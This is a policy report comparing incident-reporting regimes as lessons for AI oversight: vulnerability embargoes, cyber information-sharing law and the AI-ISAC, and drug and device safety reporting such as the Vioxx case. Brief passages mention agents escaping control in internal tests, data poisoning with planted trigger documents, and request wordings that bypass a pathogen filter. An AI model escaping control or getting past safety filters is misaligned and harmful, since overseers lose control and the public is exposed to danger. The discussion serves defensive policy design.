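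He still called the process "reasonably successful", since competitors had cooperated and major providers had protected many users at once. He thought the companies had focused too much on preventing a leak and should have told the US government, and possibly others, sooner. He had an interest in saying so, as a senior manager at the coordinator they had bypassed, but he also conceded that telling more people would have made a leak more likely.

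Giving governments a few days' notice would not have solved the problem. Manion pointed out that a Microsoft program warned qualifying governments five days before publication. Spectre and Meltdown became public six days before the planned date, so even officials covered by such a program might have received no warning.

Congress could do little about it afterward. Intel declined to testify at the Senate hearing in July 2018. John Thune, the committee's chairman, called the delays and omissions a big mistake but told reporters he preferred a solution without legislation, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). The attention did change at least one company's practice, though the change was voluntary and the company could reverse it. When researchers found a further variant of the flaws in 2018, Arm briefed the Department of Homeland Security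 before the public announcement. Kim credited discussions with Congress as well as emerging industry practice.

### Laws that require a report to the state

China and the European Union have both made some reporting of vulnerabilities compulsory, with very different triggers.

| | China's 2021 vulnerability regulation | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Vulnerabilities they discover, whether or not anyone has exploited them | Vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents |
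| Deadline | Two days | Early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72; for a vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix |
| Who receives it | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Sharing with others | Restrictions on telling foreigners before publication | The response team informs its counterparts in other countries, but can delay for security reasons |

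Sources differ on whom the Chinese duty binds. The law firm Garrigues says it applies to suppliers of network products, who must also alert the maker of a faulty component immediately. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies it to network operators, while the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) includes individual researchers. According to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, the regulation prohibits disclosure to foreign entities, although its text allows disclosure to the supplier of the affected product.

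The ministry can therefore learn of a flaw well before a patch exists, when the flaw is most useful to spies. The Commission, which advises Congress, says China's Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities that companies and researchers submit. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* cites a report by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, which found that officials share the information with state-sponsored hackers. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) is more cautious, saying a Microsoft report suggests that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised". These are all outside assessments of a secretive system, but they agree, and a vendor would be reckless to assume that the ministry uses the reports only for defense.

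Other governments face similar temptations. US agencies weigh a flaw's intelligence value against public safety before deciding whether to disclose it, although Recorded Future notes that the American process generally favors disclosure. When the EU was drafting its Act, dozens of security experts warned in an October 2023 open letter that officials would accumulate unpatched vulnerabilities, which agencies could use for surveillance and hackers could steal.

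The final Act reduces this danger by covering only flaws that someone is already exploiting. Its reporting duty was set to start on September 11, 2026. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but reporting does not in itself increase its liability. Unlike CERT/CC, the response team that receives a report must give product safety authorities the information they need to do their job.

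Neither law would have handled Spectre and Meltdown well. Intel had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws, so the EU rule would have required nothing from it during the seven months of secrecy. Under the Chinese rule, Lenovo and Alibaba might have had to tell the ministry within two days of hearing from Intel, despite their nondisclosure agreements. If vendors ran the same embargo today, China could have a legal right to know, while the United States would still depend on vendors choosing to tell it. Lawmakers would face the same choice of trigger when writing a reporting duty for AI developers. If the duty applies only after harm occurs, as most of California's SB 53 does, it misses dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet used. But a broader duty gives the state a collection of those capabilities, which it might want to use itself.

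### Shorter embargoes

AI has made secrecy less useful. On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that it would shorten its deadlines because language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will discover the same one. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can also use models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

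Under Project Zero's old 90+30 policy, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch to publish the details. Under the new rules, it will publish 90 days after its report, patched or not, with few exceptions. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028. For now, a vendor that patches quickly gets more secrecy than before. If it releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero will publish on day 90 instead of day 77.

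Project Zero is reducing the limit gradually because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich accepts that embargoes still have short-term benefits, though these are declining.

Shorter embargoes limit how long a government can stay uninformed, but they do not give it notice before the public. Project Zero also intends to keep granting rare exceptions, and Silvanovich cites Spectre and Meltdown as past examples. A similar flaw could therefore be embargoed for a long time, and vendors would again decide whether to tell officials.

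### Copying coordination for AI flaws

Attempts to build something similar for AI mainly connect outside researchers with developers. Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center in 2025. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find a flaw in an AI system either keep quiet, partly because they lack legal protection, or tell only one company. But the same flaw often affects models from several companies, so a fix by one leaves the others exposed.

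Researchers would send the center a standard form describing the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. For flaws in a model's output, they would also report how often the problem occurs, because a model may respond differently each time. The center would forward the report to those affected, such as developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set an embargo and handle requests to extend it. Longpre and Appel also want developers to promise not to sue outside researchers who follow the rules. This safe harbor would not protect the company that built the model.

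FLARE-AI, a reporting website that opened on July 1, 2026 with support from MIT's AI Risk Initiative, puts part of this into practice. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organizations could spend a day or more filling out separate forms. FLARE-AI asks for six required pieces of information and up to 30 optional ones. It then suggests recipients, including developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC, and the user chooses who should receive the report. At launch the site was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to accept reports from it directly. To reach any others, users had to download the report and send it themselves.

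A working version might have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker, since one report sent to every large developer might have prompted OpenAI to check its records sooner. Developers could also use such a channel to warn one another, but neither project requires them to report anything or gives a regulator the right to see what they know.

AI developers do take part in coordinated disclosure when the flaw is in another organization's product. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company privately reports vulnerabilities it finds, sometimes with AI tools, in other organizations' software. It sets no fixed deadline, but reserves the right to go to response teams, government agencies or the public if a vendor does not respond. Outsiders can put similar pressure on OpenAI only over flaws they can find themselves, and they would have had little chance of seeing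 its agents escape control during internal tests.

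## Cyber threats: information-sharing centers and the law that protects them

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is an association through which companies in one industry, such as banking or electricity, warn each other about cyberattacks. It learns only what its members choose to report, so it lacks the leverage of CERT/CC, which can publish a flaw reported by an outsider if the vendor does nothing. The US government began encouraging industries to set up these centers in 1998. In 2015, Congress passed a law to reduce the legal risks of sharing.

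### How a warning travels

Suppose a bank's security staff find malicious software on an employee's computer. They send the center technical details, known as indicators: the file's digital fingerprint, the internet address it contacted and the subject line of the email that delivered it. The center's analysts compare these with reports from other members, remove the bank's name if it wants to stay anonymous, and send out a warning so that other banks can block the same attack. A color label on each warning shows how far recipients may pass it on, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

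Federal agencies tell the centers about attackers they are tracking, and the centers or their members can send indicators to the Department of Homeland Security. Since 2016 the department has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that exchanges indicators in a form computers can read and act on immediately. It has separate collections for federal agencies, for all participants, and for outside organizations that sign a further agreement. The department's cybersecurity agency needs a company's consent before revealing the company's identity to other federal bodies, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the department's inspector general.

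Most of the information that companies share through ISACs concerns someone else's wrongdoing, so a bank that reports a malicious email reveals little about itself. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability is describing a fault in its own product, which would make an intermediary's task harder than that of an ISAC.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe attacks, vulnerabilities and the harm they cause, and "defensive measures", which detect or stop attacks. Companies may share either with one another or with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would forbid it. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Sharing under the Act is voluntary, and agencies may not use the Act to require it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025)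 stresses that the Act's protections apply only to companies that stay within its limits.

**Liability.** Courts must dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. For example, a customer cannot sue a bank for passing on details of an attack that involved the customer's account. A company sharing with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel to get this protection, unless it is talking to its own regulator about a threat. The immunity does not cover the conduct that the report describes, so customers can still sue a bank for neglecting to install a patch if that is how the attackers got in.

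**Antitrust.** Competitors do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators or by helping each other prevent or investigate an attack. The Act still forbids them to fix prices, divide up markets, organize boycotts or exchange plans for future competition. The exemption almost completely removes one reason not to share information, but it covers only cybersecurity information. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange between AI developers also covers other safety matters, so the Forum had to make its own antitrust arrangements.

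**Public records.** Federal, state and local governments must withhold shared indicators when someone requests them under freedom-of-information laws. A company also does not lose trade-secret protection or legal privilege by sharing. Unlike OpenAI's email to Australian officials, indicators are exempt automatically, and officials have no discretion to release them.

The Act bars federal, state and local governments from using the indicators they receive to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. Officials may still use them to write rules on cybersecurity, and prosecutors may use them against certain serious crimes. Because the bar covers only "lawful" activities, a regulator could argue that it doesn't protect a company whose security was so poor that it broke a rule. A regulator can also get the same facts from a breach notice required by another law, and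 the bar doesn't apply to facts obtained that way.

Together these provisions deal with most of the legal deterrents that Kolt and colleagues identified for AI developers. They do less to ease concerns about reputation. Anonymity helps, but a company may still fear that its peers will guess who was attacked, and the Act does not penalize companies for staying silent.

### Did protection bring sharing?

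The best figures come from AIS. The inspector general counts participants and the indicators and defensive measures they shared in each year:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
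| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

Total participation almost tripled between 2016 and 2020, then fell by 71 percent in three years. The same legal protections applied throughout, so something other than the law must explain much of the change.

FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports the main finding of the inspector general's 2024 audit, that the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The largest cause was a federal agency that had contributed about nine million indicators and stopped in 2022. Federal agencies do not need protection from customers' lawsuits or antitrust law, so that part of the fall is not evidence of whether the Act works.

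The loss of more than half the non-federal participants over the same two years is more relevant. The auditors blamed weak recruitment and recommended that the cybersecurity agency plan how to attract and keep participants. They also had trouble establishing what the service cost. According to The Record, the agency spent $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 on sharing information but could not give a more detailed breakdown.

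The recovery in 2024 depended largely on a single private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and passes on data from its own customers. It supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. It added more than four million items to each, and some items may have been counted twice. Without it, the year's total would have been below 2.3 million. If the platform left, the numbers could collapse as they did in 2022.

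The figures also do not show how useful the indicators were. DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views on the service, and only ten replied, all private organizations. Those ten found it useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to the service would have been unlikely to reply.

AIS is also only one channel. An ISAC with hundreds of members can count as a single participant, and the table excludes what companies share directly with each other. A broader review by the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments judged sharing under the Act adequate but found that barriers remained, according to a summary on Mondaq. GAO, the congressional watchdog, lists problems that agencies have tried to fix, including indicators confined to classified systems, poor data quality and late delivery. Legal immunity solves none of these problems. A company that gets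 stale or irrelevant warnings in return for its own has little reason to keep contributing, even if it is legally safe to do so.

### The lapse of autumn 2025

The Act had an expiry date, and Congress failed to renew it in time. Its protections ended on September 30, 2025, just as the federal government shut down. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security said it would keep its sharing platform running. Companies could still share information, but without the Act's legal protections.

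Tony Monell, a former Defense Department adviser quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, predicted that information sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight."

The actual effects were milder. Two weeks into the lapse, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reported that companies were passing intelligence to the government more slowly. Before the lapse, their lawyers had generally known about the sharing but had not reviewed each item. Now companies consulted them more often because they worried about the legal consequences of revealing a flaw or admitting partial fault for an attack. The effect varied between large and small companies, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Halcyon promised to keep sharing quickly. An opinion article in CyberScoop made the stronger claim that organizations were already hesitating to report incidents.

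The lapse lasted six weeks. Congress restored the Act on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. Nearly a year later, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

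This is weak evidence, since it rests on impressions rather than counts. The shutdown began the night the law lapsed, so it may also have contributed to any slowdown. Many companies expected Congress to revive the law, and a Senate bill would have protected them retroactively. On antitrust, they could rely on a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem. The members of Daniel's group had joined specifically to share information, so they would probably be among the last to stop.

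Still, the lapse suggests that immunity is not the only reason companies share. Those with established habits and contacts mostly kept sharing, though more cautiously. Daniel's remark that newcomers might have stayed away matters more for AI, because most potential participants have no such habits yet and would be deciding whether to report their first near miss.

### The law in December 2026

The Act has since lapsed a second time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It is in force as of December 5, 2026, but only until December 11, under the stopgap funding measure that DiMolfetta described in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

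A longer renewal has support in both parties. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend the Act through 2035, but by October 2026 the full House had not taken up the bill. Roll Call reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long-term extension. He wants an amendment, largely unrelated to cyber threats, to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

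Business groups are trying to bypass him by attaching a ten-year renewal of the law to the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They now cite attacks that use AI as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

Mayer Brown points out that information companies shared while the law was in force stays protected after it expires, so a company need not fear that last year's reports will become usable against it. But nobody can plan a long-term reporting program around protection that may disappear within a week because of an unrelated dispute.

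### The proposed AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing body). The AI-ISAC would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" among critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and banking.

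Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that this plan serves companies that use AI but leaves out those that build the most advanced models. They propose adding five large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with four cloud providers and four security and intelligence bodies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies would warn developers about foreign hackers and undisclosed software flaws, and the developers would share incident reports and details of new kinds of attack. None of the four bodies is a regulator in the sense used here, so officials who received a developer's report might investigate the attacker but could not fine the developer.

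Data poisoning shows why developers might need such a center. An attacker plants harmful text where a developer will collect it for training, so that the finished model misbehaves when it encounters a certain trigger. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. An attacker who posts the documents on public websites may affect several developers at once, and the first to notice could warn the others. But Banerjee and Aarne argue that existing antitrust protection does not necessarily cover such warnings, because details of how a company trains its models can look like competitively sensitive information. They want an explicit safe harbor for developers that share information about these attacks.

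Daniel takes a similar view of the 2015 Act. He believes its definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs. The Act's current definition of a threat excludes acts that only violate consumer terms of service, and some distillation may fall under that exclusion.

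There is no public evidence that the AI-ISAC had opened by early December 2026, and its intended leader seems to have lost influence. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House left the department's cybersecurity agency off the new task force. Experts warned that the task force could therefore struggle to work with infrastructure operators. On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those reports would come from victims, not from the developers of the models involved.

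*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that instead proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector in its own right, with the cybersecurity agency in charge of protecting it. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center, and opens with Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability.

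An AI-ISAC that worked like existing ISACs would handle some findings well, such as the technical traces of the attack on Hugging Face. The Act would probably have protected Hugging Face and OpenAI in sharing those traces, because the traces came from a real intrusion into a computer system.

The 2015 Act is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities because it defines a threat as an action against an information system, and a capability that nobody has used is not an action. Anthropic could share the software vulnerabilities that Mythos found, since a vulnerability counts as an indicator, but the Act does not clearly cover test results showing how good the model is at finding them. It is also doubtful that the Act covers a way of wording requests that gets past a filter on pathogen questions, because the filter protects the public rather than the computer system. The Act does not cover a test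 showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen at all. A developer could still send that result to an AI-ISAC, but the Act would not stop a regulator from using it against the company.

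## Drug and device safety: manufacturers, monitoring committees and the Uppsala centre

US drug makers have no protection equivalent to the 2015 Act's bar on regulators. They must report evidence against their own products to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can take those products off the market. Safety concerns about a drug reach regulators by three main routes: from doctors through the manufacturer, from clinical trials through an independent committee, and from national reporting centers through a shared database in Uppsala, Sweden.

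### From the doctor to the manufacturer to the FDA

Suppose a patient on a new drug develops liver failure. Reporting is voluntary for US doctors, so the doctor can tell the FDA, the manufacturer or nobody. A manufacturer that hears of the case must report it to the FDA. The federal rule in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives it 15 calendar days if the reaction is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. The company reports other reactions quarterly for the drug's first three years on the market and annually after that.

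Manufacturers supply most of the reports the FDA receives, so the agency depends heavily on companies for evidence against their own products. The FDA's reporting rule leaves companies little room to filter this evidence, because they must report a reaction whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. They cannot withhold a case while disputing the cause. They must also review foreign cases and unpublished papers, investigate each serious and unexpected reaction, and keep their records for ten years. If a company fails to report, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug.

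The rule avoids the circularity of California's SB 53 except when a reaction occurs in a study of a drug already on sale. In that case, the 15-day deadline applies only if the company itself concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused the reaction.

Companies get little protection in return for reporting. A report does not count as an admission that the drug did harm, and the company may deny that it did. But the rule does not limit how the FDA can use a report, so the agency can act on what it reads. Companies replace patients' names with codes, and the FDA does not release the names of doctors or hospitals, but the agency always knows whose drug a report concerns.

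### Reactions that nobody reports

A manufacturer can pass on only the adverse reactions it learns about. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had not reached one, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

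Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80 percent of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95 percent of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median was 95 percent even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and its reporting program received reports of 4 percent of them.

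These estimates are old and come from very different settings, so 94 percent is a rough guide. Still, a doctor usually has much less to lose from a report than the manufacturer does. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update an earlier review, which had found that under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals knew and believed about reporting. Legal protection alone would probably not solve that problem, which could also arise inside an AI company if the engineer who sees a near miss does not recognize it as one.

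### What pooling adds

The World Health Organization began pooling countries' reports of suspected side effects in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has run the database since 1978. National centres in more than 150 countries collect reports from doctors, patients and companies and send them to Uppsala, where analysts look for patterns and alert the national authorities. The Uppsala centre cannot order a warning or withdraw a drug.

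One simple way to find a pattern is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of reports on one drug that name a reaction with the share for all other drugs. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on a new drug, 20 of which name liver failure, and 50,000 reports on other drugs, 100 of which name liver failure.

- New drug: 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%
- All other drugs: 100 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2%
- Proportional reporting ratio: 2% ÷ 0.2% = 10

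If the new drug were like the others, analysts would expect about two reports of liver failure instead of 20. If the same reports were divided equally among 20 countries, each national center would have 50 reports on the new drug, and only one would name liver failure. The ratio in each country would still be 10, but few officials would act on it because it would rest on a single patient. A common rule of thumb requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least two and a statistical test. Uppsala uses a related measure that gives less weight to results based on few reports.

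A ratio of 10 is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It does not show that the drug causes liver failure, or that patients who take it are ten times as likely to suffer it. The ratio is calculated from reports, which don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. It may also be high because doctors prescribed the drug mainly to people whose livers were already failing, or because a news story prompted a burst of reports. The FDA publishes lists of possible signals under a 2007 law, and stresses in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that a listed drug does not necessarily carry the risk. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, the agency also cautions that the individual reports it now publishes daily cannot on their own show how common a reaction is.

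Under-reporting does not distort the ratio when it is uniform. If doctors failed to report 94 percent of every reaction to every drug, both percentages in the example would stay the same, though analysts would have fewer cases. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem, because doctors readily suspect a drug when a patient develops a rare skin disease, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis seems to need no explanation. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a 2026 study, notes that reporting systems are poor at detecting events that are already common, such as heart attacks. Researchers usually need a comparison group to detect those.

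### Committees that see the results first

In a blinded clinical trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo or an older treatment. The sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, generally does not know either, because anyone who saw the early results might treat patients differently or change the trial to get a better outcome. But if the drug is killing people, somebody needs to find out before the trial ends.

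Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains that a data monitoring committee periodically reviews a clinical trial's unblinded results and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor sets up the committee, but its members work independently of the trial team. The committee is generally the only group that can see both safety and effectiveness results by treatment while the trial is running, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*.

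A data monitoring committee is an unusual intermediary because it sees early trial results that the sponsor does not, so the sponsor cannot suppress them. But the committee advises the sponsor, not the FDA, whereas auditors in some industries have a duty to alert a regulator. US regulations also don't require most sponsors to have a committee. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) identifies one exception, emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. For other studies the FDA only offers advice, most recently in its nonbinding draft *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

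### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

Merck sold rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, as Vioxx. Older painkillers can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding because they block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Rofecoxib blocked only the other. Some researchers suspected that this would upset the balance between a substance that prevents blood clots and one that promotes them. Merck scientists expected more heart problems with rofecoxib than with aspirin in a proposed comparison, according to a November 1996 company memo described by the Los Angeles Times (2004).

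Merck gave the FDA the laboratory data behind this theory in 1998, when it applied for approval. Merck's trials in about 5,400 patients had shown no excess of heart attacks or strokes, and the FDA approved the drug in May 1999. Two later trials did show an excess. The figures come from Merck's own account, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), and those for APPROVe are preliminary.

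| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 1999 to March 2000 | February 2000 to September 2004 |
| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586 who had had precancerous growths in the colon |
| Daily dose of rofecoxib | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison | Naproxen, an older painkiller | Placebo |
| Acute heart attacks | 20 of 4,047 on rofecoxib; 4 of 4,029 on naproxen | 20 of 1,287 on rofecoxib; 8 of 1,299 on placebo |
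| Patients with any confirmed clotting event, including strokes | 45 on rofecoxib; 19 on naproxen | 45 on rofecoxib; 25 on placebo |
| Relative risk of a clotting event (95% confidence interval) | 2.38 (1.39 to 4.00) | 1.96 (1.20 to 3.19) |

In the VIGOR trial, which tested whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, patients taking the drug had 54 percent fewer ulcers, perforations and bleeds. Merck had planned to analyze heart problems only in data pooled from many trials, but VIGOR's monitoring committee asked for a separate analysis of VIGOR's own data. Without that request, the fivefold difference in heart attacks might have taken longer to surface.

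Merck says it announced the results and sent them to the FDA in March 2000. Senator Charles Grassley (2004), who led a Senate inquiry, gave the date as June, when Merck also proposed changes to the label. Either way, the FDA had the finding within about three months of the trial's end.

The two sides disagreed over what the result meant. VIGOR had no placebo group, because untreated arthritis patients would have suffered and dropped out, so the result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck preferred the second explanation because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. It also pointed to two unfinished trials of rofecoxib in people with early Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. Patients on the drug had slightly fewer clotting events than those on placebo (relative risk 0.85), but the confidence interval ran from 0.53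 to 1.35, so the data could not rule out a risk about a third higher than on placebo.

A later paper, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined the results of many trials and concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. It estimated that naproxen lowered the risk of heart attack by about 14 percent, far too little to explain VIGOR's results. HCPLive's *Vioxx Adverse Events May Have Been Identified Years Earlier* describes another analysis, which found a higher risk than with placebo in trials completed by December 2000. Merck's own pooled analysis that September, covering more than 28,000 patients, had found no such difference. The critics had hindsight, but the disagreement shows why a regulator needs the underlying data and its own analysts as well as the company's interpretation.

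An FDA advisory committee discussed VIGOR in February 2001. The agency changed the label on April 11, 2002, 22 months after the date on which, according to Grassley, it had received the results. He accused Merck of marketing the drug aggressively in the meantime, while most doctors and patients knew little of the risk. Until Congress gave it the power in 2007, the FDA could not order a company to change the label of a drug already on sale. It had to negotiate the wording or threaten to withdraw approval.

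The new label described the heart attacks in VIGOR and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. It also cited the reassuring data from the Alzheimer's trials. When Merck finished analyzing those trials in 2003, the overall risk of clotting events was the same on rofecoxib as on placebo, but patients on rofecoxib seemed to have fewer events during the first 18 months and more after that. Merck did not see this pattern in its other trials and attributed it to chance. Thirty-six patients on rofecoxib had died during treatment, compared with 19 on placebo, but the company saw nothing in the causes of death to suggest the drug was responsible. It gave the final data to regulators and to APPROVe's monitoring committee in late 2003 and early 2004.

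One of Merck's Alzheimer's trials had no monitoring committee, so nobody outside the company had the job of asking about those deaths while the trial was running. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, incorrectly told the Senate that all of Merck's trials of long-term use had included one.

**How APPROVe ended the argument.** APPROVe compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so nobody could credit the difference to naproxen. Its monitoring committee reviewed the unblinded results about every six months and twice asked for investigators to be reminded to watch patients' blood pressure. In September 2004 it found that patients on rofecoxib had about twice the risk of a clotting event. According to Merck, the two groups began to diverge only after 18 months, the same point as in the Alzheimer's trials. News of the result then traveled in stages:

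- On September 17, the committee recommended that patients stop taking the drug.
- On the evening of September 23, Merck learned of the recommendation, after the committees running the trial had discussed it.
- On September 27, Merck asked the FDA for a meeting.
- On September 28, it told the agency that it would withdraw rofecoxib.
- On September 30, it announced the withdrawal and told patients in the trial to stop taking the drug.

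The regulator therefore waited ten days for a finding that an independent committee already considered serious enough to stop treatment. Merck did not know about it for most of that time. A duty to pass the finding on could have removed the delay, but ten days is short compared with the four years since VIGOR.

FDA staff disagreed about the agency's performance. Kweder credited its vigilance for the long-term trials that exposed the danger. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, a colleague, Graham (2004), listed earlier warnings, beginning with Merck's study 090. He said the study found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks before the FDA approved the drug, although Merck's account classes it as done after approval. Graham's own research with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente had also found a higher risk at the 50 mg dose. He presented it in August 2004,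 a month before the withdrawal, after supervisors had questioned one of his conclusions.

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib. The 2026 study of early detection calculates that the drug could have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure applies APPROVe's excess risk to every user, including people who took the drug for a few weeks. It is therefore probably much too high, though even a small fraction of it would be a very large number of people.

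Merck can be faulted for how it interpreted and promoted the VIGOR results, but it did not hide them from the FDA. The main failure came after the FDA received them. The finding was ambiguous, Merck had a plausible excuse, and the FDA could do little short of banning the drug. An intermediary for AI findings would face the same problem if it passed a worrying test result to a regulator that could neither order a better test nor restrict the model in the meantime.

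### The device reports that the public could not see

Medical devices have a separate reporting system. Manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Doctors and researchers search it for devices that fail more often than they should. From 1997, however, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting program allowed some manufacturers to leave certain incidents out of MAUDE and send the agency quarterly summaries instead.

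The FDA meant the program for "well-known and well-characterized events" with particular devices, according to *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019). The agency argued that summaries let its staff review familiar problems more efficiently. This is a reasonable aim, since thousands of near-identical reports can hide a new danger, and companies still had to report deaths individually. But a surgeon may not know about a problem that the FDA knows well, and a sudden rise in a familiar malfunction is important information.

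In March 2019, KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, revealed that the program had covered about 100 devices and that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. One of the devices was the surgical stapler, which surgeons use to close tissue inside the body. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen one malfunction, surveyed leading colleagues and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew someone who had. The public database contained only 84 reports of harm involving staplers, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 through the program, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. A researcher who calculated a reporting ratio from the public data would have missed more than 99 percent of the cases.

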